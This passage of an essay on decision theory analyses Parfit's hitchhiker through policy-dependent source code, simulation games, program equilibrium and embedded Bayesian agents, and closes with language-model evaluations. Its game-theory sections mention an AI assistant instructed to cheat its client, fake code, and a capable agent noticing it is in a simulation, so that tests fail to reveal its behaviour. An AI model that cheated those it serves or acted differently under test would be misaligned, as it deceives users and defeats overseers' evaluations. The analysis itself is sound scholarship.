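Taylor's other alternative, which she calls policy-dependent source code, starts from the fact that each program determines a single policy. If the robot had taken Y on reading "A", its policy would have been different, so its code could not have been A. It would have been some other program, say B, and the robot would have read "B". Taylor therefore thinks there is a mistake in the original question of what would have happened if the robot had read "A" and then taken Y.

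We normally assume that what an agent has seen so far can depend on its earlier acts but not its later ones. Taylor drops this assumption for agents that learn their own code, because what such an agent reads depends on its whole policy, including acts it has yet to perform.

The hitchhiker in the city has read PAYER. If it were going to refuse, its program would instead have been something like REFUSER. The driver would have read REFUSER and, 99 times out of 100, left the hitchhiker in the desert. Otherwise the hitchhiker would have reached the city and read REFUSER there. So it compares −$10,990 for paying with −$990,000 for refusing, and pays. FDT uses the same figures, but on this view the world in which the hitchhiker refuses is no longer impossible, since it is logically possible for a traveller to run REFUSER and die of thirst. Taylor thinks the view fits most naturally with UDT, because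 the agent varies its whole policy.

Since the hitchhiker's observations now include its own code, its policy must specify what to do for every program it might read. One such policy is to refuse after reading PAYER and pay after reading anything else. The program that carries out this policy is not PAYER, so a hitchhiker that reads its code correctly never reads PAYER. It therefore always pays, and a driver can safely pick it up. Its willingness to refuse matters only if someone can deceive it, for instance by showing it a forged printout of PAYER at the cash machine.

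Taylor compares learning one's source code to learning what a reliable predictor has forecast. On this comparison, a hitchhiker that reads "my code pays" is in the same position as an agent that sees a full transparent box. Both have good evidence about what they will do, but they shouldn't hold that evidence fixed when they consider doing something else.

### The variant that Yudkowsky and Soares reject

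Yudkowsky and Soares considered and rejected a similar proposal. Their FDT agent asks, "What if this very decision process produced a different conclusion?" A variant, FDT′, asks what would happen if the agent used a different decision function. The agent's real function, d, goes through a list of other functions, works out how well the agent would do with each, and imitates the best. Because d isn't on the list, the agent seems not to have to imagine d returning something it doesn't return.

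Suppose the list contains PAYER and REFUSER, and the driver has analyzed d. If the agent imagines running REFUSER while her prediction about d stays at "pay", refusing seems to bring both the rescue and the $1,000. To avoid this mistake, it has to imagine that everyone who predicts d does so as if d behaved like REFUSER. It must then still ask what would follow if d returned something else, so Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that the variant makes the problem no easier.

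Taylor's proposal escapes this objection because it changes the past as well. The driver reads REFUSER, which the agent has been running since before she met it, so she doesn't analyze d and get the wrong answer. But changing the past may lose some of the dependence that FDT was designed to capture. Yudkowsky and Soares want an agent's choice to vary with the choices of anyone else who computes the same function, even if the two have no common history. If aliens had independently written the program A, changing what the robot's programmers wrote would presumably leave the aliens' program unchanged.

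### Which program, and in what world?

Many programs refuse to pay in the city. One always refuses, another refuses only on Tuesdays, and a third never repays anybody for anything. A reader objected that Taylor's view doesn't settle which of them the agent would have had. Taylor agrees that this is a theoretical problem, but she thinks the choice of program makes no difference in most decision problems, and that sometimes a whole family of programs will do. The driver will turn away an agent with any program that refuses today, but if the agent also has a bank loan, it matters whether the imagined program repays it.

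Another reader suggested changing the program as little as possible. If A returns X, the agent should imagine a program A′ exactly like A except that it returns Y in this one situation. The idea comes from Judea Pearl's "twin network" method, which uses two copies of a causal model with the same background conditions. One copy represents what happened, and in the other we change the event we are asking about and see what else changes. Taylor accepted this as one way of working out her view.

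For PAYER, the smallest edit replaces the word "pay" with "refuse", but we also have to decide when the edit happens. If it happens at the cash machine, the driver has already read the original code, so refusing saves $1,000, which is CDT's answer. If it happens when the programmers write the code, the driver reads the edited version and the hitchhiker should pay. Changing as little as possible seems to favour the later edit, since it leaves more of history alone, so an early edit needs some other justification. Taylor herself called some ways of making the change "stupid", such as inserting special cases into the code, and noted that they could do badly on a problem like Troll Bridge.

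Demski objected at first that this view only moved the contradictions further back, because a different program would conflict with the process by which the programmers wrote the real one. Taylor answered that the process would have been different too. An agent that reads B should expect to learn that its programmers wrote B for some reason. The explanation would eventually end in different initial conditions, different random events, different laws of physics, or a different location for the agent in the world.

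Demski then objected that such a world might be nothing like ours. Suppose an agent faces the five-and-ten problem repeatedly, and going left has always paid $10. Its program maximizes its winnings, so it goes left. To evaluate going right, it must imagine a program that would go right despite this experience. Such programs might exist mostly in worlds where this game is very rare and going right would probably pay $100. Expecting $100, the agent would go right and collect $5. A hitchhiker could make the same mistake if it thought that only rich companies build agents that refuse to pay, and that those companies also supply plenty of water. It would imagine that if it refused, it would never have been in much danger.

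Demski also described a series of "exception" selves. Exception number N behaves normally until it has played at least N turns and gone right on no more than 1/N of them, and then it goes right. Suppose that a tenth of these programs are in worlds with much higher rewards, and that number ten is one of them. When the real agent's share of right turns falls to 10%, number ten would go right. The agent can think of itself as number ten if it goes right, but going left would prove that it isn't. So it keeps going right about once in ten turns, and averages $9.50 a turn instead of $10. Demski said he was "playing fast and loose" with how such an agent might reason.

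Taylor replied that if a maximizer goes right, then either going right maximizes its winnings, or it is maximizing something else, or it isn't a maximizer at all. Someone who keeps the code fixed has to accept the first explanation, which she considers the strangest. She conceded that the other two might still be strange enough to cause trouble. Demski found the view more plausible after this exchange but still expected the exception selves to defeat it. His objection seems stronger, because an agent can make a mistake even when the world it imagines is perfectly coherent, if that world has little to do with the choice it faces.

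Schwarz makes a similar complaint about motives in *Why would you do that?* Someone afraid of heights sensibly stays away from the edge of a cliff. If she had gone to the edge, she presumably wouldn't have been afraid, and she may well prefer a life without that fear. A theory that lets her motives vary with her act would therefore imply that she should have gone to the edge.

Demski also worried about how much the agent must ignore. On Taylor's view, the agent chooses a policy without taking for granted what it has read about its code. If it also sets aside everything it has worked out by logic, it has no reason to trust its beliefs about which programs lead to which acts, since those beliefs depend on reasoning. Taylor wants the agent to set aside its observations but keep its logical conclusions. She thinks spurious proofs would then do no harm, because an agent that has proved "A returns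 X" can still suppose that it had other code. Demski liked this separation because attempts to treat logical and empirical uncertainty alike had failed, but it also felt wrong to him. In *Coherent Care* (2026), he still considers it a drawback of UDT that someone must choose the agent's starting beliefs, including which mathematical truths it should know.

### The smoking lesion again

Taylor expects her view to have much in common with EDT, because both treat the kind of agent you are as a consequence of your policy. She compares the exception selves to the smoking lesion problem. An agent that makes odd exceptions gets evidence that an odd process produced it, much as a smoker gets evidence of having the lesion.

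In Yudkowsky and Soares's version of that problem, 99% of people with the lesion and 1% of people without it get the fatal cancer. Suppose that 90% of smokers and 10% of non-smokers have the lesion. An EDT agent that applies these figures to itself calculates:

E(U | smoke) = $1,000 + 0.108 × $1,000,000 = $109,000

E(U | don't smoke) = 0.892 × $1,000,000 = $892,000

It doesn't smoke, although smoking would have given it $1,000 and left its chance of cancer unchanged.

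Demski argues in *Coherent Care* that we can't consistently put every agent into this problem. A CDT agent that knows its own theory knows that it will smoke, so it can't believe that the statistics apply to it. In *Smoking Lesion Steelman*, he had repaired the problem by using robots that can't read their own code. Half of them love smoking and half don't, and a hunter destroys every smoke-lover, whether or not it smokes. The payoffs are these:

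| Robot | Smokes | Doesn't smoke |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke-lover, which the hunter destroys | −90 | −100 |
| Other robot, which survives | −1 | 0 |

A robot's decisions use its real preferences, but its beliefs include nothing about them, so smoking is evidence that it is a smoke-lover. Under CDT, smoke-lovers should smoke, because smoking gains them 10 whatever the hunter does, but under EDT they hardly ever smoke. Demski assumes that all the robots occasionally smoke at random, and by a reader's calculation, smoke-lovers smoke only 1.5 times as often as this random rate. Smoking then raises a robot's probability of being a smoke-lover from 50% to 60%, which makes both acts worth −50 to a smoke-lover. Demski adds that updateless reasoning doesn't help here.

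If the robots can read their code, a smoke-lover learns that the hunter will destroy it whether or not it smokes, so under EDT it smokes and gets −90 instead of −100. Policy-dependent source code can remove this advantage. If the robot supposes that by not smoking it would have had a typical non-smoking program, it imagines being one of the robots that the hunter spares. It therefore doesn't smoke, and the hunter destroys it anyway. It does worse than under EDT because it doesn't hold fixed what it has read about itself.

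A minimal, early edit to the program would solve this. A smoke-lover with one line of its program changed is still a smoke-lover, so the hunter still destroys the robot, and it might as well smoke. The same kind of edit gives the hitchhiker a reason to pay, because the driver reads the changed line. But then nothing in the programmers' past explains why they wrote a different line, and Taylor wanted a history without unexplained breaks like this.

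In the discussion *Thoughts on Modeling Naturalized Logic Decision Theory Problems in Linear Logic*, she gives her own argument against imagining violations of the laws of physics. Suppose a demon watches for violations and will destroy the universe if it finds one. The demon should make no difference to anyone's decisions, because no violation ever happens. But an agent that imagines acting otherwise by imagining a violation must also imagine the end of the universe. She directs the argument at CDT, but it applies equally to imagining an unexplained edit in the programmers' office.

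### Taylor's later work

Taylor presented policy-dependent source code as an unfinished theory. She argued that a theory of logical counterfactuals faces a built-in obstacle, because the worlds it describes are incoherent, and that her own proposal faces no such obstacle. Her proposal needs a collection of deterministic universes instead of one, and she now says it works less well than she thought when she proposed it.

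In her later work, she favours nonrealism and uses linear logic, in which a proof uses up its assumptions the way a purchase from a vending machine uses up a coin. Applied to the hitchhiker, the agent would have one "in the city" token, which it could exchange for either the result of paying or the result of refusing. The agent has a choice because the rules allow either exchange, but it can make only one, so there is no fact about what the other would have brought. The agent can conclude that its program returned "pay" only after paying.

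One reader asked what linear logic adds to earlier approaches, and Taylor answered that it handles decisions with several steps more neatly and doesn't require an endless search for proofs. Another critic objected in *Thoughts on Modeling Naturalized Logic Decision Theory Problems in Linear Logic* that almost any formal system would avoid the five-and-ten problem, so avoiding it is weak evidence for Taylor's system, and asked for more philosophical argument. Taylor replied that she wanted a precise setting in which an agent has real choices and also believes that they match a particular program's output, and that she wasn't aiming to solve the five-and-ten problem.

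In this model, a hitchhiker that reads "my code pays" before choosing might accept this as certain. It can then plan to refuse, derive that its program returned both "pay" and "refuse", and use that contradiction to prove that refusing will earn it $1,000,000. An agent that looks for the best guaranteed result would then refuse, making what it read false. Such an agent therefore can't correctly know that it will pay until it has paid.

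## How do agents fare when others can read or predict them?

So far the driver has read every agent she meets, without effort, and gotten 99 in 100 right. A more realistic driver might read a program only when it was worth the effort, and agents might adjust to how often she looked. Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has models of this kind, which let us check whether agents that pay still do better than those that don't.

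### A driver who has to pay to look

*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies games in which one player can pay to simulate the other. In its main example, Alice has $100,000 and is thinking of letting an AI assistant from a company called Bobble manage it. If the assistant cooperates, it makes a $50,000 profit, which Alice and Bobble share equally. But Bobble may have told it to cheat, in which case it takes the whole $150,000.

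A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player could do better by changing only their own. In every Nash equilibrium of this game, Bobble cheats with high probability and Alice keeps her money in the bank. Bobble then shares some of the assistant's code, so Alice can pay a programmer $7,000 to simulate the assistant and tell her what it will do. The assistant can't tell whether she has done so, or at least can't react to it.

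If Alice always simulated, Bobble would never cheat, and she would be wasting $7,000. If she never did, Bobble would always cheat. The new equilibrium lies between these extremes:

- Bobble cheats 7% of the time. Trusting blindly then costs Alice 7% of $100,000 on average, which is exactly the price of a simulation.
- Alice simulates five times in six and trusts blindly the sixth time. Cheating then earns Bobble a sixth of $150,000 on average, which is the $25,000 it would get by cooperating.

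Alice gains $16,250 on average and Bobble $25,000, whereas without simulation both got nothing.

Kovařík and colleagues remark that Parfit's hitchhiker is a variant of this game. Suppose the trip costs the driver $100 in petrol and time, so that she gains $900 if the agent pays and loses $100 if it refuses. Reading the agent's program costs her $5 and tells her for certain what it will do. The first figure in each cell is hers and the second is the agent's:

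| The driver | The agent's program pays | The agent's program refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Drives on | $0, −$1,000,000 | $0, −$1,000,000 |
| Stops without reading | $900, −$1,000 | −$100, $0 |
| Reads, and stops if the program pays | $895, −$1,000 | −$5, −$1,000,000 |

Let k be the cost of reading, c the driver's loss when an agent cheats her, and q the probability that the agent's program refuses. The driver is indifferent between reading and trusting blindly when

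q × c = k, so q = k/c = 5/100 = 5%

Now let s be the probability that she reads. The agent is indifferent between the two programs when

−$1,000 = s × (−$1,000,000), so s = 0.1%

The same formulas give the figures for Alice and Bobble. In their game, k/c is 7/100 and Alice's rate of simulation is 1 − 25/150, where 25 is Bobble's gain from cooperating and 150 is its gain from cheating someone who trusts it. For the hitchhiker, we can measure gains relative to being left behind. Paying is then worth $999,000 and cheating a trusting driver is worth $1,000,000, so the rate is 1 − 999,000/1,000,000, which is again 0.1%.

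In this equilibrium, agents that pay do no better than agents that refuse. A refuser rides free 999 times in 1,000 and dies once, which averages −$1,000, the same as paying every time. Payers' earlier advantage of $979,010 depended on a driver who read everyone she met, even when nearly all of them were honest, and it disappears when she reads only as much as she needs to.

How often the driver reads agents' programs depends on how tempting it is for them to cheat, not on the price of reading. If that price falls from $5 to $1, she still reads one program in 1,000, but only 1% of agents refuse to pay for the lift. If she charged $500,000 for the lift, she would have to read half the programs.

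The game also has a worse equilibrium, in which the driver never stops and never reads. If fewer than one agent in 180 would pay, reading an agent's program isn't worth $5 to her. And if she won't read it, an agent gains nothing from being programmed to pay. So being readable doesn't guarantee a rescue, because the driver must also expect reading to be worthwhile.

### When simulation helps and when it hurts

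Kovařík and colleagues prove that simulation can help both players whenever a lack of trust in the simulated player is the only obstacle. They define these as games in which both players would do better than in any equilibrium of the original game if the simulated player could bind itself to one act in advance. If simulation is cheap enough and a technical condition about ties holds, such games gain a new equilibrium that is better for both players. The hitchhiker case belongs to this class, because a binding promise to pay would get the agent home and earn the driver $900.

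In other games, agents do worse when others can predict them. Suppose two people could found a business that would earn each of them 100. One of them will keep the profits in an account with a four-letter password. The other could try to guess it, but a wrong guess would send her to prison, so she doesn't try and the business goes ahead. If she can easily simulate her partner choosing the password, she will steal the money. Her partner foresees this and refuses to start the business, so neither earns the 100. A hitchhiker may have secrets too, and a driver who can read its whole program might find its bank account number as well as its intention to pay.

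Being read can also give the agent power over the driver. If simulation has a negative cost, for example because someone subsidizes it, the simulator always simulates, so the simulated player in effect moves first. A hitchhiker in that position needn't offer $1,000. If its program pays exactly $101, a driver who reads it and cares only about money will still stop, because her costs are $100. Kovařík and colleagues give an example in which this power harms the simulator, even though simulation is free and optional.

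All of these results assume that the agent chooses once, before the driver decides. Bobble gives its assistant an instruction that stays in force. The model therefore supports having a program that pays at least as often as it supports not having one, but it doesn't include a rescued agent deciding whether to pay.

Glass (2026) defends a similar assumption in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*. His players submit written strategies that everyone can read. A strategy that took the money where another shares it would be a different document, so others would treat it differently. Players cannot deviate unobserved later. Glass concludes that such a setting rewards functional decision theory (FDT) over causal decision theory (CDT). That does not seem to follow, because a CDT agent would also submit a cooperative document, just as it would rewrite its code before the driver copied it. The two theories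 recommend different actions only if the agent faces a further choice after others have read the document, as the hitchhiker does.

The model also applies only if the code is genuine. Kovařík and colleagues warn that the other party might hand over fake code or change the program after sharing it, and that a capable agent might notice that it is in a simulation. Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass have studied a weaker kind of exposure, in which a player who changes its mind has some chance of giving itself away, much as Parfit's man might by blushing. If that chance is above 0.1%, changing its mind leaves the hitchhiker worse off on average.

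### Selection instead of calculation

In an evolutionary model, types of agent that do well become more common, without anyone having to work out an equilibrium. Suppose that 1% of agents would pay, that each agent meets our original driver once, and that survivors leave descendants of their own type. The driver rescues 99% of payers and 1% of refusers, so the ratio of payers to refusers rises by a factor of 99 each generation. Over three generations, the share of payers rises from 1% to 50%, then 99%, then 99.99%.

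When the driver pays to read hitchhikers, selection no longer favours payers as clearly, and neither payers nor refusers take over permanently. Once refusers fall below 5% of the population, she stops reading, and each refuser saves $1,000. When they rise above 5%, she reads everyone, and the refusers die in the desert.

In *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, Noah Topper sets FDT agents against agents that use other theories, and he argues that FDT's strengths extend to classical problems in game theory. He treats evidential decision theory (EDT), CDT and FDT as rival attempts to maximize expected utility. He would adopt whichever does this most effectively, without first settling which has the most sensible view of what would happen if the agent acted differently.

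Two of his assumptions matter a great deal for agents that cooperate. He assumes that a decision procedure returns the same result whenever it gets the same input, so two FDT agents in the same position choose alike. He also gives each agent all the relevant information about the other players. To see what this second assumption can do, take a prisoner's dilemma with these payoffs:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
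|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 2 | −1 |
| **You defect** | 3 | 0 |

Suppose a fraction f of the population uses FDT, the rest use CDT, and everyone can see who uses which. FDT agents cooperate with each other and defect against CDT agents, so they average 2f. CDT agents get 0, so FDT spreads from any starting share.

Now suppose that nobody can tell the types apart. An FDT agent that cooperates averages 2f − (1 − f), or 3f − 1. If it defected, so would every other FDT agent, and it would get 0, so it cooperates when f is above a third. But the CDT agents then average 3f, which is 1 more, so they spread until FDT agents are down to a third of the population and no longer gain by cooperating. FDT does better in the first case only because the agents can tell the types apart.

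The hitchhiker's driver supplies this knowledge herself, since her whole task is to tell agents that will pay from those that won't. The desert therefore favours agents that pay. But selection acts on an agent's type before the driver decides, so, like Greene's measure of success, it doesn't tell us what an agent in the city should do.

### Programs that read each other

In 2004, the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz proposed a model in which each player submits a program that takes the other player's program as input and then chooses an act. If neither player could do better by submitting a different program, the pair of programs is a program equilibrium. Tennenholtz's simplest example is a program that cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of it and defects otherwise. In the prisoner's dilemma, two copies of this program cooperate. If one player switches to a program that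 defects, the other player's program defects too, so neither player has a reason to switch.

That program is fragile, because an extra space in the other program's code is enough to make it defect. A sturdier one, DupocBot, looks at what the other program does:

```
def DupocBot(opponent):
    if there is a proof, at most k symbols long, that
         opponent cooperates with DupocBot:
        return "cooperate"
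    else:
        return "defect"
```

The name stands for "defect unless proof of cooperation". Nobody can exploit DupocBot as long as its proof system proves only truths, because it never cooperates with a program that defects against it. If the statement "DupocBot cooperates with DupocBot" has a short enough proof, two copies playing each other will both find it and cooperate. By a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, such a proof exists when k is large. The same kind of self-fulfilling proof misled the agent at the cash machine, but here it helps both players.

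Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, proved results of this kind in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. They also settled an open problem about DupocBot and its mirror image, CupodBot, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other program defects. Their argument is short:

1. The proof system treats the words "cooperate" and "defect" symmetrically, so swapping them throughout a proof yields another proof of the same length.
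2. Swapping them throughout DupocBot's code yields CupodBot. When the two meet, they must therefore do opposite things.
3. DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, so DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates.

The hitchhiker's situation is simpler than this in one way, because only the driver reads a program and her reasoning doesn't have to be circular. She wants to know what the agent's code returns on the input "in the city". For PAYER, the two-line program that pays, she can prove the answer in a few lines without Löb's theorem.

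A driver who works like DupocBot stops only if she finds a proof that the agent will pay. She never rescues an agent that would refuse, but she may leave behind one that would pay if its code is hard to analyze. Paying is still the better policy if there is any chance that she finds the proof, because agents that refuse always die. A driver who works like CupodBot stops unless she can prove that the agent will refuse, so an agent could be rescued without paying by making its refusal hard to prove.

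An honest agent can be hard for a driver to analyze. Suppose a hitchhiker first searches for a proof that the driver is a certain well-known thief, and pays if it finds none. It pays an ordinary driver, but to prove this, she must prove that its search fails. Duclaux and colleagues show that such a proof may need more symbols than the search itself was allowed. For some pairs of programs in their collection, the outcome depends on an open question about how long these proofs have to be. A hitchhiker that wants a lift should therefore have code that pays and is easy to check.

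The other difference is the order of moves. In the prisoner's dilemma, neither program observes the other's move before acting, although each may have proved what it will be. The hitchhiker acts after the driver has given the ride. Tennenholtz's model can represent this by letting the agent submit a whole policy. PAYER and a driver who checks whether the agent will pay then form a program equilibrium, while an agent that submitted REFUSER, which refuses to pay in the city, would be left in the desert. But the agent again submits its program before the rescue, when even a CDT agent would choose PAYER.

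### How much does the driver need to see?

People and companies rarely see each other's complete code, so Duclaux and colleagues give each program only partial information, a set of probabilities about which program it is facing. They first prove that if each player could replace its program with another that acts differently but looks the same to the other player, the equilibria in which nobody randomizes have exactly the same outcomes as those of the original game, where nobody can read anything.

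The proof works for one player at a time, and the same reasoning applies to Parfit's Hitchhiker. If the driver can't tell a program that pays in the city from one that refuses, the agent does better running the one that refuses. The driver can expect this, so she leaves the agent in the desert whichever of the two it runs. A driver who only tests the program on sample inputs can't tell the two apart, because a program may pay in every test and still refuse on the one input she didn't try. Testing protects her only if the agent can't distinguish a test from really being in the city.

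They then measured how much information cooperation requires, using eight programs that play the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs above. They varied two quantities:

- The level of transparency is the share of the uncertainty about the other program that a player's information removes, from 0 to 1.
- The level of caution is the probability a program demands before it cooperates. At 0.8, it must think it at least 80% likely that it faces a program with which it would cooperate if it knew.

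They also simulated populations in which programs that earned more than average became more common. With caution at 0.8 and information about how programs behave, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 was mutual defection. At 0.48, an equilibrium with full cooperation appeared, and every simulated population reached it. With caution at 0.5, the threshold was 0.14, or 0.07 if the information was about the programs' text. With caution at 1, cooperation required complete transparency.

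How sharp this jump is depends partly on the answer to the open question about proof lengths. Under the opposite assumption, high transparency still led to full cooperation, but there was no single threshold. The thresholds also come from eight particular programs, so the numbers won't carry over to other games, though cautious partners will probably still need to see more.

The driver in Parfit's Hitchhiker gains $900 if the agent pays and loses $100 if it doesn't, so she should stop for any agent she thinks has more than a 10% chance of paying. If agents that didn't pay also stole her $9,000 car, she would need to be more than 91% sure. In both cases, the agent benefits if she sees a sign that correlates with paying. Once she has stopped, an agent that could refuse to pay without changing that sign would gain $1,000, so these models don't resolve Parfit's question.

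### Agents that learn to predict themselves

With programs such as PAYER, only the driver makes predictions. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that learn to predict their own actions along with everything else. An ordinary learning agent has beliefs about an environment and treats its own policy as outside that environment. The paper's "embedded Bayesian agents" have beliefs about whole universes, each of which includes the agent. Such an agent updates its probabilities for these universes by Bayes' rule as it acts and observes, so it learns about itself and the world together.

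The agent's own acts are then evidence about what others will do. If it gives weight to universes in which another agent came from the same factory, or reached a similar solution to a similar problem, then finding itself cooperating makes it more confident that the other will cooperate. It chooses as EDT recommends, so it cooperates in a prisoner's dilemma with its exact copy, and it doesn't have to read anyone's code to do so. It also has to be uncertain about its own acts while it is learning. This makes it a working example of an agent with option credences, the probabilities for one's own options that Levi thought deliberating agents should not have.

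The main guarantee depends on a condition called a "grain of truth", which requires that the true universe be among those the agent considers possible. This is hard to meet because the true universe contains other agents that are also modelling their universe, including this agent, and a set of hypotheses rich enough to cover them all tends to require agents outside the set. Meulemans and colleagues address this problem with reflective oracles, a mathematical device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult the oracle, and that randomizes where a definite answer would lead to contradiction. Their most general agent assigns some initial probability to every computable universe and favours those with short descriptions. A universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two different agents, so this agent expects others to resemble it before seeing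 any evidence.

When the condition holds, the agents' predictions converge to the true probabilities, and their behaviour approaches what Meulemans and colleagues call a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent does what is best, or nearly best, according to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its acts are correlated with those of others. In a Nash equilibrium, by contrast, each agent does what is best on the assumption that the others' acts stay fixed when it changes its own.

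In a subjective equilibrium, experience corrects the agent's beliefs about what it does, but may never test its beliefs about what it doesn't do. A hitchhiker that wrongly believed refusing to pay would cause a lightning strike could pay on every trip, predict the outcome of every trip correctly and never discover its mistake. So paying in such an equilibrium doesn't necessarily show that the agent understands anything about drivers.

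While an embedded Bayesian agent is still uncertain about the rescue, it has the same reason to pay as the dazed agent that had to press a button without knowing where it was. But it updates on everything it observes, so on a single trip it refuses to pay at the cash machine once it has seen the city, as any EDT agent would.

An agent may have a reason to pay if it expects further journeys. Suppose it expects to be stranded once more and to meet a driver who will read the same program. Paying today is evidence that it would pay then, so it should be more confident of a second rescue, which is still undecided. Even if paying twice costs it $2,000, a rise of more than 0.2 percentage points in its chance of surviving is worth that much. The agent has no such reason to pay on a trip it knows is its last.

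The guarantee is also about the long run, but a hitchhiker that makes one mistake in the desert gets no more data. The theory adds an account of how an agent could come to know, without reading its code, whether it would pay.

### Language models

Researchers have begun to ask language models about problems of this kind, but very little of the evidence concerns the hitchhiker. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's tests of its model Claude Opus 4.7, more capable models had attitudes more favourable to EDT. This trend alone doesn't suggest that such models would pay the driver, because an agent following EDT refuses to pay once it reaches the city, and almost all of the test questions have the same answer under EDT and FDT.

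According to the discussion under *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a LessWrong post, the set contains a few cases, like Parfit's hitchhiker, XOR blackmail and counterfactual mugging, in which EDT disagrees with FDT and other updateless theories. Emery Cooper counted 17 questions on which Claude Opus 4.7 didn't fully agree with EDT, leaving out some that also measured other attitudes. Only two of the 17 were cases of this kind, and her count doesn't identify them. Departing from EDT would have meant leaning towards paying on a hitchhiker question, or towards refusing to pay on an XOR blackmail question.

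The researchers tentatively plan to add more questions on which updateless theories and EDT disagree. Even if a model always chose "pay", a driver would still need to know what it would do with $1,000 at stake, because the model loses no money by answering a multiple-choice question.
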